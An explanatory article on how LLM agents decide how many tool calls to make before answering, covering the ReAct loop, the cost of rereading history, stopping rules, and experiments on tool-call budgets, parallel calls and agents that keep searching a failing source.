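# How LLM agents decide how many tool calls to make before answering

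## How an agent works and what can end its run

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. By itself, a model can only produce text. It cannot look up today's news or open the files on a user's computer, and its recall of its training data is unreliable. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results before it answers. A tool call is one request by the model to an outside function, such as a web search, a page fetch or a command. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

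The depth of a run is the number of tool calls an agent makes before it answers or something stops it. Usually nobody sets the depth beforehand. After each result, the agent either makes another call or answers, and a stopping rule is any condition that decides between the two. Some stopping rules operate inside the model, while others belong to the harness, the ordinary program around the model that runs the tools, keeps the history and can end the run.

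### The loop

The loop in its present form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting", which researchers had mostly studied separately. A model that only reasons writes out its steps but draws every fact from memory, while one that only acts issues commands without writing down a plan. A ReAct model alternates between the two. It writes a thought and then an action, the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

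In Yao and colleagues' notation, the model at step t has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which contains every result o and action a so far, and it picks the next action using a policy π(a_t | c_t). They enlarged the set of possible actions to include any string of language, and they call an action of this new kind a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no result. It only adds to the context, so the model can read its own notes at the next step.

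"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" gives the model three actions for answering questions with Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if the page does not exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase. "Finish" submits an answer and ends the run. The model finishes the same way it searches, by generating the command as text, and no separate component checks whether the evidence is sufficient.

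Current agents work much the same way, with structured requests in place of typed commands. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a request, and the application runs the tool and sends back the whole conversation with the result at the end. This repeats as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same design in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The Codex loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, which may be an answer or a question. In this basic form, the harness checks only the type of the reply, so a wrong answer also ends the run.

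### One question, three calls

*ALR²* (2024), a paper on answering questions from long texts, includes this example question: which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the Apple Remote was first designed for? An agent with the three ReAct actions could proceed as follows.

The agent begins with the thought that it must first find the program, then searches for "Apple Remote". Suppose the opening sentences of that page describe a remote control that Apple released in or after October 2005 but do not name the program. The second call looks up "originally designed" on the same page and returns a sentence naming Front Row, a media program on the iMac. The third call searches for Front Row and returns a page explaining that users control the software with an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys. The agent then finishes with the answer "keyboard function keys".

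The depth of this run is three, but the model ran four times, once for each call and once for the answer. The agent could not have made the third call first, because the name Front Row does not appear in the question. The fourth time, the model's input contained the question and all the thoughts, calls and results so far. The full record of a run, including the answer, is called its trajectory.

### What depth costs

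A model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the history each time. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output). A search result from the first call therefore adds to the cost of every later step.

Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and suppose that each call adds 1,500 tokens to the context, counting the model's own text and the tool's result. A run with n calls needs n + 1 readings, and the total input is

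2,000 × (n + 1) + 1,500 × n(n + 1)/2.

With 5 calls, the model reads the 2,000-token prompt six times, for 12,000 tokens. It reads the first 1,500-token addition five times, the second four times and so on, for 15 readings and 22,500 tokens. The total is 34,500 tokens. With 50 calls, the prompt accounts for 102,000 tokens and the additions for 1,912,500, a total of about 2.01 million, or about 58 times as many as with 5 calls.

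The squared term comes entirely from rereading. In the 50-call run, the first addition accounts for 75,000 input tokens and the last for only 1,500, so a useless first call adds fifty times as many input tokens as a useless last call. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to make fewer calls, describes the overhead of a call as compounding for this reason. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves documents once and answers from that one prompt has no such growth.

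Caching lowers the price of rereading an agent's history. The provider stores its computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. An agent's history normally grows only at the end, so almost all of each request can be read from the cache. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) splits the cost of each step into three parts: old tokens at the cached price, new tokens at the input price, and output. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic's price list for the Claude models, storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

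At the prices for Opus 5.5, which start from $4 per million input tokens, the example comes out as follows. Output is extra.

| Tool calls | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34,500 | $0.14 | $0.05 |
| 10 | 104,500 | $0.42 | $0.10 |
| 20 | 357,000 | $1.43 | $0.23 |
| 50 | 2,014,500 | $8.06 | $0.77 |

Caching makes the 50-call run about ten times cheaper, and going from 5 calls to 50 then multiplies the cost by about 15 instead of 58. The cost still has a squared term from rereading, which makes up about a tenth of the cached bill at 5 calls and half of it at 50. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear in the length of the conversation, whereas *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) estimates that caching only shrinks the squared term in the cost. Both can be true if Bolin means the fresh computation,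 which does grow linearly, because the provider still charges something for every token it reads back from the cache.

The discount also has conditions. By default, Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so it can expire while a slow tool is running. Changing the list of tools or switching models mid-run forces the whole history to be processed again. Cached text also still takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. According to *The Harness Effect* (2026), a harness that combines caching with compaction and keeps bulky results outside the context can bring the growth close to linear. The shorter version may omit something a later decision needs, a risk that Yang, Li and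 colleagues raise for compressed memory in general in *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026).

Besides the cost of tokens, Yang and colleagues include separate terms for the cost of tools and retries. Each call also takes time. Real tool results vary widely in size, so the measured token use of real agents is less regular than this sum.

### What can end a run

Five kinds of stopping rule cover most designs:

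- The model chooses to answer.
- The run reaches a cap on calls, tokens, time or money.
- A check, such as a test suite, accepts the answer.
- The evidence stops improving, because recent calls have brought nothing new.
- The model or the harness judges that the next call is not worth its price.

Whichever condition comes first ends the run. The basic loop contains only the first rule, and a developer has to add the others.

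A cap on steps is the easiest stopping rule to add, but it applies whether or not the answer is ready, so the application needs a way to handle unfinished runs. Yao and colleagues allowed ReAct 7 steps on one set of questions and 5 on another. If it had not answered by then, they sampled 21 chains of reasoning from the model without tools and took the most common answer. When Anthropic's own servers run the tools and a run reaches the iteration limit, they return it marked as paused, and the application can send it back to continue.

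An agent's tool-call budget is the number of calls it may make in one run. The model is not always given this number. An enforced cap is a limit that the harness or platform applies whatever the model does. An advisory budget is a limit stated in the model's instructions, which the model is expected to follow but can exceed. An agent can plan its calls to fit an advisory budget, but it cannot do so for a cap it has no information about.

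Checks work best in programming, where a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests and reads the results, and a harness can end the run when the tests pass. This rule is only as reliable as the tests, and most factual questions have no comparable test. If the Apple Remote agent had answered "Siri Remote", no program could have rejected the answer without being given the right one.

Detecting that the evidence has stopped improving requires a definition of what counts as new. Ye and colleagues distinguish repeated calls from calls that differ from all earlier ones but still return nothing new that bears on the task. A repeated call closely matches an earlier one in its tool, arguments and result, so a harness can catch it by comparing records. Detecting the second kind, such as an aimless search or a second confirmation of a settled fact, takes a judgment about meaning, usually by another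 model. The last rule on the list is harder still to apply, because it requires an estimate of how much a result would improve the answer before anyone has seen it.

Without any of the added rules, a run can become a runaway loop, in which the agent keeps making calls without progress and without an effective limit. Yao and colleagues print the record of an agent in a text-based household game whose task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent picked up the knife and gave the command to clean it at the sink, but it had not gone to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent went around the countertops, gave the same command, got the same result and started around the countertops again. This agent acted without writing thoughts, but ReAct agents also fell into repetition. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because they generated text by always taking the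 most probable next token.

### Stopping too early and calling too much

Premature stopping means answering when further calls would still have been worthwhile. If the Apple Remote agent stops after its second call, it knows the program's name but has to guess the device. "Siri Remote" is a plausible but wrong guess, and *ALR²* shows a model giving that answer to this same question. Tool overuse means making calls that the answer did not need. The same agent overuses its tools if it has read about the function keys and then searches three more sites to confirm them, which adds three results to the user's bill without changing the answer.

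Overuse of tools raises the bill and the waiting time, so an operator can detect it without knowing whether the answers were right. A run that stops too early looks cheap and efficient until somebody checks the answer. An operator who watches only costs will therefore tend to correct overuse and may well cause more runs to stop too early.

Any fixed number of calls will be too few for some requests and too many for others. In the examples that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand to show the model the format, finding out whom the *Simpsons* character Milhouse was named after takes two calls. Finding the elevation of the area that the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into takes four. A cap of three would cut off the Colorado question, and a required minimum of four would waste calls on the Milhouse question. One of the four Colorado calls was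 needed only because "High Plains" turned out to name two different regions, which nobody could have told from the question. Other requests need no calls at all, and Anthropic lists translation and summarization among them.

Ye and colleagues name another factor besides the needs of the task, which is how much the people running the agent are willing to spend for a higher success rate. Someone waiting in a chat window and a company checking a contract could reasonably want different depths of research for the same question.

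ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks*, a summary of an account by Anthropic's engineers, reports that their research agents explored too little on some queries and used too many tokens on others. The engineers responded by writing ranges into the prompt, with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and more agents for comparisons. These ranges are advisory, and the model still has to recognize which type of question it has been given.

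## Search agents given a larger tool-call budget

If a research agent explores too little, an obvious remedy is to let it make more tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* by running the same web search agents on the same questions under several call limits, mainly on a benchmark called BrowseComp.

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Without tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of them correctly. The questions tend to describe the answer through a series of indirect clues. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained a research agent called AgentFounder at Alibaba, give an example in this style. It asks which buyer at a biennial aircraft trade fair placed exactly as many firm orders as options. The fair shares its name with a city that has a museum with a pyramid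 in front. The museum drew high single-digit millions of visitors around the time of a global sports event, and a citywide nuisance had made the authorities call in the transport operators the year before. The answer is Riyadh Air, which ordered 25 aircraft at the 2025 Paris Air Show and took options on 25 more.

### Accuracy under a limit

Liu and colleagues write the agent's task as an optimization problem. The agent follows a policy π, which covers everything about how it reasons and picks its calls, and the best policy solves

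maximize E_x[ 1{ŷ_π(x) = y(x)} ] over π, subject to c_i(x; π) ≤ b_i for every tool i and every question x.

Here ŷ_π(x) is the agent's answer to question x, and y(x) is the right answer. The term in braces is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, so the expectation E_x is accuracy. The agent makes c_i calls to tool i and may make at most b_i. The agents had a "search" tool, which returns titles and short excerpts, and a "browse" tool, which fetches a whole page.

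The limit holds for each question separately, so an agent cannot save calls on an easy question and spend them on a hard one. Unused calls also earn nothing under this objective, since a correct answer after 3 calls counts the same as one after 100. Liu and colleagues therefore measure cost separately, once the run is over:

C(x; π) = c_token(x; π) + Σ_i c_i(x; π) · P_i.

The first term is the price of all tokens, with cached input at its lower rate. In the second, P_i is the price of one call to tool i, which they set at $0.001 for both tools. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro in a plain ReAct loop cost 9.9 cents per question. It made about 16 calls, which accounted for only 1.6 cents. The rest was for tokens, many of them used to read the results of the calls.

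### A limit that few runs reached

Giving this agent a budget ten times larger made little difference. It answered 10.3% of BrowseComp questions correctly with 10 calls per tool, 10.5% with 30, and 12.6% with 100. The last figure is an average of three runs with a reported spread of ±1.2 points, so some of the gain may be chance.

The agent hardly used the extra calls. It made an average of 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100, and opened only 1.3 or 1.4 pages either way. It used up its searches on about 9% of questions with a budget of 30, 0.8% with a budget of 50, and none with a budget of 100. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 could therefore affect only the 0.8% of questions that reached the limit of 50.

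Liu and colleagues found that the agent stopped because it had settled on an answer or got stuck, while it still had tool calls left and room in its context window. Nearly nine in ten of its answers were wrong, so many of these runs seem to have stopped too early, although that depends on whether more calls would have led to correct answers.

More searching alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. With the same budget of 100 tool calls, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 30 searches per question, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got 10.0% right. Liu and colleagues suggest that Pro needs fewer searches because it has more knowledge from training.

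### Showing the agent its budget

The plain ReAct agent had an enforced cap on tool calls but no running count of how many remained. Liu and colleagues left the model unchanged and added text they call the Budget Tracker. After each tool result, the harness inserts a short block showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many are left. The model reads this block before it writes its next thought.

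The instructions at the start of the run also include advice for each level of the budget:

| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | up to 2–3 | explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | close gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 narrow query | at most 1 | verify one fact or finish |
| under 10% | 1 query or page in all, if essential | | answer, or give "None" |

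Each query counts separately, even when the agent sends several in one request.

With the tracker and a budget of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 12.8% accuracy, about the same as the plain agent with a budget of 100. It cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9, or 31.3% less, and made 40.4% fewer searches. But it cost more than the plain agent with the same budget of 10, which cost 5.2 cents per question. With the tracker, the agent searched slightly more, 8.5 times instead of 7.9, and opened 1.1 pages instead of 0.6. It answered more questions correctly partly because it used more of its budget, particularly to read more whole pages. Stating a budget can also make an agent stop closer to the limit, so an increase in calls does not by itself show better judgment.

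With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 14.6%. Scores improved in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, though mostly by only one or two points. The comparison does not separate the effect of the count from that of the advice about what to do at each level.

The effect was much larger where the cap interrupted many runs. Liu and colleagues tested a coding agent using Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which consist of repairs to real software. Without the tracker, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks under a cap of 50 calls and 63.0% under a cap of 70. With the tracker and a cap of 50, it solved 55.4%. Under that cap, it averaged 45.7 calls with the tracker and 46.0 without, at nearly the same cost. A likely reason for the improvement is that a cap can end a run before the repair is finished,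 and an agent that reads the count can finish in time.

### BATS

The tracker leaves the decision to stop entirely with the model. BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), by Liu and colleagues, adds a written plan and a check on every proposed answer.

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into two groups. Exploration clues are broad and produce candidates, while verification clues are narrow and serve to confirm or reject a candidate. In the air show question, the pyramid in front of the museum would be a good place to start, and the equal numbers of orders and options would help to test a buyer.
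2. It writes a plan in the form of a tree, in which branches stand for alternative leads. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done and notes the calls spent on it. Failed steps stay in the plan so that the agent does not repeat them.
3. It searches and reads pages, with the Budget Tracker's count in view, and revises the tree as results come in.
4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt goes through the question clause by clause and labels each clause as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
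5. The same prompt then picks one of three outcomes. It accepts the answer if every clause is satisfied. It continues on the same path if a few clauses remain open, the path looks sound and enough budget is left. It pivots to another path if the evidence contradicts the answer, if searches keep failing, or if the budget is too small to rescue the present plan.
6. After a pivot, a summary replaces the old history. It records what the agent found, why the attempt failed and what to try next.

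BATS stores each accepted answer and starts another attempt with the remaining budget. The run ends when the budget for either searches or page visits runs out, and a judge model then chooses among the accepted answers.

With 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.6% on BrowseComp using BATS, compared with 12.6% using plain ReAct. BATS also helped Claude Sonnet 4 (19.1% compared with 12.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.3% compared with 9.7%). So the same model with the same tools could answer at least some of the questions on which the plain agent had stopped.

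BATS made about 87 searches and 14 page visits per question and cost $1.10, eleven times as much as plain ReAct. It answered 12 more questions correctly per hundred, so each extra correct answer cost roughly $8. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 200 BrowseComp questions by giving the plain agent the same number of calls, spread over several independent runs, and taking its most common answer. BATS scored higher at every budget. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer scored above 37% at about $0.23 per question. Repeated runs of the plain agent cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar score.

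To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues used that same early-stopping version and removed one component at a time:

| Version, stopping at the first accepted answer | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| Full BATS | 18.7% | 39.1% |
| Without the plan | 17.0% | 34.6% |
| Without the check | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| Without either | 14.6% | 32.9% |

The check mattered more on BrowseComp, and the plan mattered more on the Chinese questions. There were only 289 Chinese questions, though, so a difference of a few points on them is uncertain.

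Using the rest of the budget after the check first accepted an answer raised the BrowseComp score from 18.7% to 24.6%. If the check accepted only correct answers, continuing could not have raised the score. Apart from chance, the 5.9-point gain must come from questions where the check accepted a wrong answer and a later attempt found the right one. The check is useful for deciding where to search next but unreliable for deciding when to stop.

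A strict check can also lead an agent to reject a correct answer. AgentFounder correctly named Riyadh Air at its fiftieth step, but it took the nuisance in the question to be rental scooters, when the intended nuisance was an outbreak of bedbugs. A clause-by-clause check that caught this mismatch might have led the agent to abandon its answer.

### When a higher limit helps

BATS changes both how the agent works and how much it searches. Other experiments change only the tool-call limit, and in these, raising it helps as long as the previous limit was stopping runs before they finished.

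The pattern is clearest in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), whose agent looks up facts in a structured database instead of on the web. With a limit of 10 calls, the agent ran out before answering 62 of the 148 questions in one set. With a limit of 30, it ran out on only 3, and accuracy had stopped rising. At that limit, the average run took about 11 turns. A limit set near the average would have interrupted many runs, because a minority of questions needed far more.

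*K-BrowseComp* (2026) reports that when models answering Korean web questions were allowed 20 searches instead of 10, K-EXAONE's score rose by 4 points and Gemma 4's fell by 1.

*DeepStress* (2026) compares many search agents by recalculating their results under different tool-call limits. Agents whose runs are all of similar length reach their final accuracy early, while those with more varied runs, such as GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort, keep improving as the limit rises. The agents' accuracy ranking settles only at around 50 calls, so a test with a limit of 10 could favor an agent that would lose with a limit of 100.

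### Several calls at once

Lin, Liew and colleagues at Salesforce (2026), in *W&D*, found a much longer climb with OpenAI's GPT-5. They also varied the number of calls the agent makes in each turn. Many current models can issue several calls together, which the harness runs at the same time before returning all the results. They inserted a message before every turn that told GPT-5 how many calls to make if it made any. These are the results on the first 100 BrowseComp questions, with the average number of turns in brackets.

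| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 3 calls per turn | 8 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% (9.7) | 48% (9.2) | 56% (10.0) |
| 25 | 55% (20.3) | 68% (16.0) | 67% (13.4) |
| 50 | 60% (31.9) | 66% (21.0) | 65% (15.7) |
| 100 | 66% (45.7) | 68% (23.8) | 63% (15.2) |
| 150 | 70% (49.8) | 73% (21.0) | not tested |
| 300 | 67% (54.7) | not tested | not tested |

With one call per turn, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 66% as the limit increased from 10 turns to 100. Beyond that, the differences are too small to interpret, since chance alone can move a score on 100 questions by about five points. The average run lengthened only from 46 turns to 55 when the limit tripled from 100 to 300. GPT-5's accuracy plateaued, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's had, but at a much larger budget and a much higher level.

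Possible reasons include the model and the harness. Lin and colleagues told the agent how many turns it had left, an idea they took from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. They also required it to answer when it reached the limit. So their single-call agent already had something close to a Budget Tracker.

An agent making three calls per turn under a limit of 25 reached 68% accuracy in 16 turns, or roughly 48 calls. An agent making one call per turn under a limit of 100 reached 66% with about 46 calls. The parallel agent thus needed about a third of the turns for nearly the same accuracy and number of calls. Fewer turns lower the cost because the model rereads its history once per turn, however many calls the turn contains. In one comparison by Lin and colleagues, making three calls at a time instead of one cut the cost of 100 questions from $102.50 to $65.70 and the average time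 per question from 25 minutes to 15.

However, making more calls per turn cannot fully replace taking more turns. Ten turns with eight calls each allow about 80 calls but gave only 56%. Calls in the same turn cannot build on each other's results, and the Apple Remote question needed calls that did.

Lin and colleagues read the runs to see why parallel calls improved accuracy. In one case, the agent had to find football matches that met conditions about the referee, yellow cards and substitutions. The single-call agent put every condition into one query and got poor results, while the parallel agent sent a separate query for each World Cup's referees. In another case, a tool failed to read a document about university fees and returned an invented figure. The single-call agent accepted it, but the parallel agent had asked several times and received conflicting figures, so it searched again.

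They also tried varying the number of calls per turn during a run. A schedule of three calls per turn for the first 25 turns, then two, then one, scored 74%, against 68% for a constant three. They take this as evidence for exploring widely first and narrowing down later. This is weak evidence because the two schedules are identical for any run that ends within 25 turns, and the average run took about 24. When the model chose the number itself, advised to start wide, it scored 72%.

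On all 1,266 questions, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort reached 62.2% with parallel calls, compared with the 54.9% OpenAI had reported at high effort. Open models gained less from parallel calls in these tests; DeepSeek-V3.2 rose only from 38% to 39%. Training may increase that gain. In *RACE* (2026), a trained agent for questions that involve images used 0.9 to 2.4 fewer rounds than its untrained counterpart on three benchmarks and scored 2.6 to 5.0 points higher. Most of its additional calls were parallel.

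### Why correct runs are often short

Many papers sort finished runs by length and compare how often the short and long ones were right. The short runs were nearly always right more often, but this comparison doesn't show how a larger tool-call budget affects accuracy.

Su and colleagues did this for AgentFounder on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp. Accuracy generally fell as the number of calls rose, and runs with more than 40 calls were right only 17.5% of the time. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, gives similar figures for BrowseComp. Its search agent was right in 88% of runs that finished within 25 rounds of calls, 64% of those that took 25 to 50, and fewer than 30% of those that took longer. Correct runs averaged 42.5 rounds, while wrong ones averaged 92. *Rufus-Air* concludes that searching further stops helping beyond a certain point.

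Hard questions take more tool calls and also produce more wrong answers, so lower accuracy in long runs does not show that the extra calls caused the errors. Many long runs are on questions the agent would probably have failed with any number of calls. AgentFounder scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, where its runs have a long tail of heavy tool use, and 71.9% on WebWalkerQA, a website-navigation benchmark where most of its runs were short.

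A second problem would remain even if all questions were equally hard. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of finding the answer, and the agent stops when it finds the answer or reaches a cap on calls. Raising the cap from 20 calls to 100 then raises accuracy from 33% to 87%. Yet in the log of runs under the higher cap, every run of fewer than 100 calls is correct and almost every run of exactly 100 is wrong. Someone who reads only that log would conclude that long runs are harmful and might lower the cap, which would reduce accuracy.

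*K-BrowseComp* also found that wrong runs used more searches than correct ones for most of the models it tested, but it warns that this does not show whether a larger budget would help. One model, A.X-4.0, searched less when it was wrong, which is consistent with stopping too early.

The same caution applies to a plateau that Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *InfoMosaic-Bench*. Their benchmark has 621 tasks that require specialized tools, such as maps and financial databases, with a limit of 20 calls. GLM-4.5's accuracy rose with the number of calls up to about eight, then leveled off or fell. Du and colleagues attribute this to redundant results, which is plausible, but they do not report assigning different numbers of calls to the same tasks. The tasks that took more than eight calls may simply have been harder, so this evidence is a poor basis for capping calls at eight.

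Only an experiment that changes the tool-call limit while keeping the questions fixed can separate the two explanations. Liu et al. and Lin et al. ran such experiments, so their results are the better guide to how much another call helps.

### Runs of hundreds of calls

Some developers have trained agents to search for longer. MiroMind presented *MiroThinker* (2025) as an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls per task, whereas earlier open agents made fewer than 100. To fit these calls into a 256,000-token context window, the harness keeps all the model's thoughts and calls but only the five latest tool results. The largest version scored 47.1% on BrowseComp.

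MiroMind trained the model first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After the second stage, the 30-billion-parameter version made many more calls per task and scored 8 to 10 points higher on average. *MiroThinker* presents this as a law of "interactive scaling", in which performance improves with the depth of interaction as it does with model size. But reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to write better queries or judge sources better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra calls. *MiroThinker* reports that some of those calls contributed little or repeated earlier ones.

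MiroMind's next report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), no longer treats longer runs as a goal. It argues that long runs can accumulate errors and that the goal should be "effective interaction", meaning reliable individual steps and checks on the reasoning. The turn limit for BrowseComp fell from 600 to 300. An agent that reaches the limit without an answer discards everything and restarts from the question, up to five times, so a single question can still take 1,800 turns.

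The version called H1 checks individual steps and the whole chain of evidence, and can send the agent back to search further instead of answering. This is similar to the check in BATS. H1 scored 88.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 74.0% for MiroThinker-1.7 without these checks, but the checks also use more computation.

### BrowseComp scores in 2026

Liu and colleagues found their ceiling in models from 2025. By March 2026, the leading general models had passed 80% on BrowseComp. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0% and GPT-5.4 at 82.7%, and newer models have appeared since. The best systems no longer typically stop after 14 searches with 12.6% of their answers right. In the smaller 2026 experiments on Korean questions and on graph databases, gains are still uneven or level off once the limit is high enough for runs to finish.

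Recent scores are also a weaker measure of search depth than they seem, because many developers no longer test a single continuous run. Under a policy called discard-all, the harness deletes all earlier calls and results when the context fills up, and the model continues the task. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, applies this policy at 95,000 tokens. *Rufus-Air* objects that this turns one long run into a series of independent attempts, and reports a single run with a fixed budget instead.

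The harness may matter as much as the model. Lin and colleagues measured 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with single calls on their 100 questions. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* lists a published score of 67.6% for the same model, which DeepSeek obtained with discard-all. The different question sets explain at most part of that gap. *Jais 3* notes that the scores in its own BrowseComp comparison are not strictly comparable because the harness differs between models.

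## Search agents whose source has stopped helping

A larger tool-call budget helps only if further calls can still return useful information. A search tool can stop helping without giving an error message. Its index goes out of date, or the searches drift off topic, and the agent keeps receiving irrelevant text. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a search tool fail this way in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They recorded each agent's assessment of the results separately from its next action. Most agents identified the results as useless but kept searching.

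In one run, every search by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, returned unrelated text, and the model labeled each result irrelevant. At the sixth step, its output included the fact that a person named Barlow is in a band, which had not come from the search tool. It kept searching until it ran out of actions and never answered. When the harness forced it to answer after five useless results, it answered the same question correctly.

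### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions came from HotpotQA and, like the Apple Remote question, required facts from two Wikipedia pages. Each question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agents had ReAct's three actions (search, lookup and finish) and could act up to eight times, including the answer, so an agent that answered could read at most seven results.

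To simulate a failure, the harness replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. It did so in six patterns:

- The source never fails.
- Every result fails.
- The first result fails, and the source then recovers.
- The first two results fail, and the source then recovers.
- The first three results fail, and the source then recovers.
- The first two results are real, and everything after them fails.

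An agent's overall success is its average over the six patterns, so no simple habit does well. An agent that quits at the first useless result misses sources that would have recovered, and one that never quits wastes the whole run when the source never recovers. The agents did not know the patterns, but one that did could work out when to give up. If the first result fails, four patterns remain possible and the source never recovers in only one of them, so the chance that it will never recover is one in four. That chance rises to one in three after two failures and one in two after three, and after four it is certain.

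After each result, Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's judgment of that result, its beliefs about its chances of success, and its actual next action. To get the judgment, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy. They used another copy to ask how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. The questions never appeared in the real run, so they could not influence it.

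### Judging the results and acting on them

Every model whose judgments were recorded called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. On first seeing one of the two paragraphs that mattered, most models called it useful 77 to 98% of the time, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called these paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

The next table covers questions on which the source never worked and the agent judged five results in a row useless. It shows how often the agent, without intervention, went on to answer before it ran out of actions.

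| Agent | Answered after five useless results |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 |

So five of the seven agents in the study answered at most 7% of such questions. The exceptions were Search-R1, which its developers trained specifically to search, and Claude Sonnet 5, whose individual judgments the researchers did not save.

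Many of these agents could have answered correctly without searching further. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after its fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions (40%). For the three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering at that point would have succeeded 15 to 17% of the time. What they actually did succeeded at most 7% of the time and took about 2.5 more calls.

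The one-word verdicts given on request seem to reflect the agents' own judgment. The open models often judged results in their ordinary reasoning too, and those judgments agreed with the one-word verdicts 87 to 96% of the time. After five results judged useless in their reasoning, the small models answered on at most 0.4% of questions.

The agents' reported beliefs do not support the idea that they all kept searching because they expected it to help. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering immediately. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B reported that answering was the better choice, but it answered at only 32 of them.

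Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that a model judges search results less objectively when it wrote the query, a tendency they call inertia bias. They collected 245 cases in which the result summaries were clearly irrelevant and the right move was to search again. Almost all models did about 15 to 30% better when the results appeared as outside information than when they followed the model's own search.

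The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The inertia test scores the model's next action, searching again or opening a page, so a model that saw the results were irrelevant and opened one anyway would count as having misjudged them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the models gave their judgments with their own searches in view and were still nearly always right. But that task was easier, because text from an unrelated question is simple to recognize.

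### Comparing runs at the same step

Agents do sometimes stop searching, but a success score doesn't show why. One test is whether an agent answers more often after four or five failed results in a row than after one or two. If the source fails from the start, this test can't separate the effect of failures from the effect of step number, because a longer run of failures also means a later step. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had read, scored +0.50.

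Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. Suppose an agent has just read its fifth result, and consider two possible histories:

| History | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | useless | useless | useless | useless | useless |
| Interrupted | useless | useful | useless | useless | useless |

In both histories the agent has used the same number of actions, has the same number left and has just read a useless result. The time-matched contrast, Δ, is the probability of answering after the unbroken history minus the probability of answering after the interrupted one.

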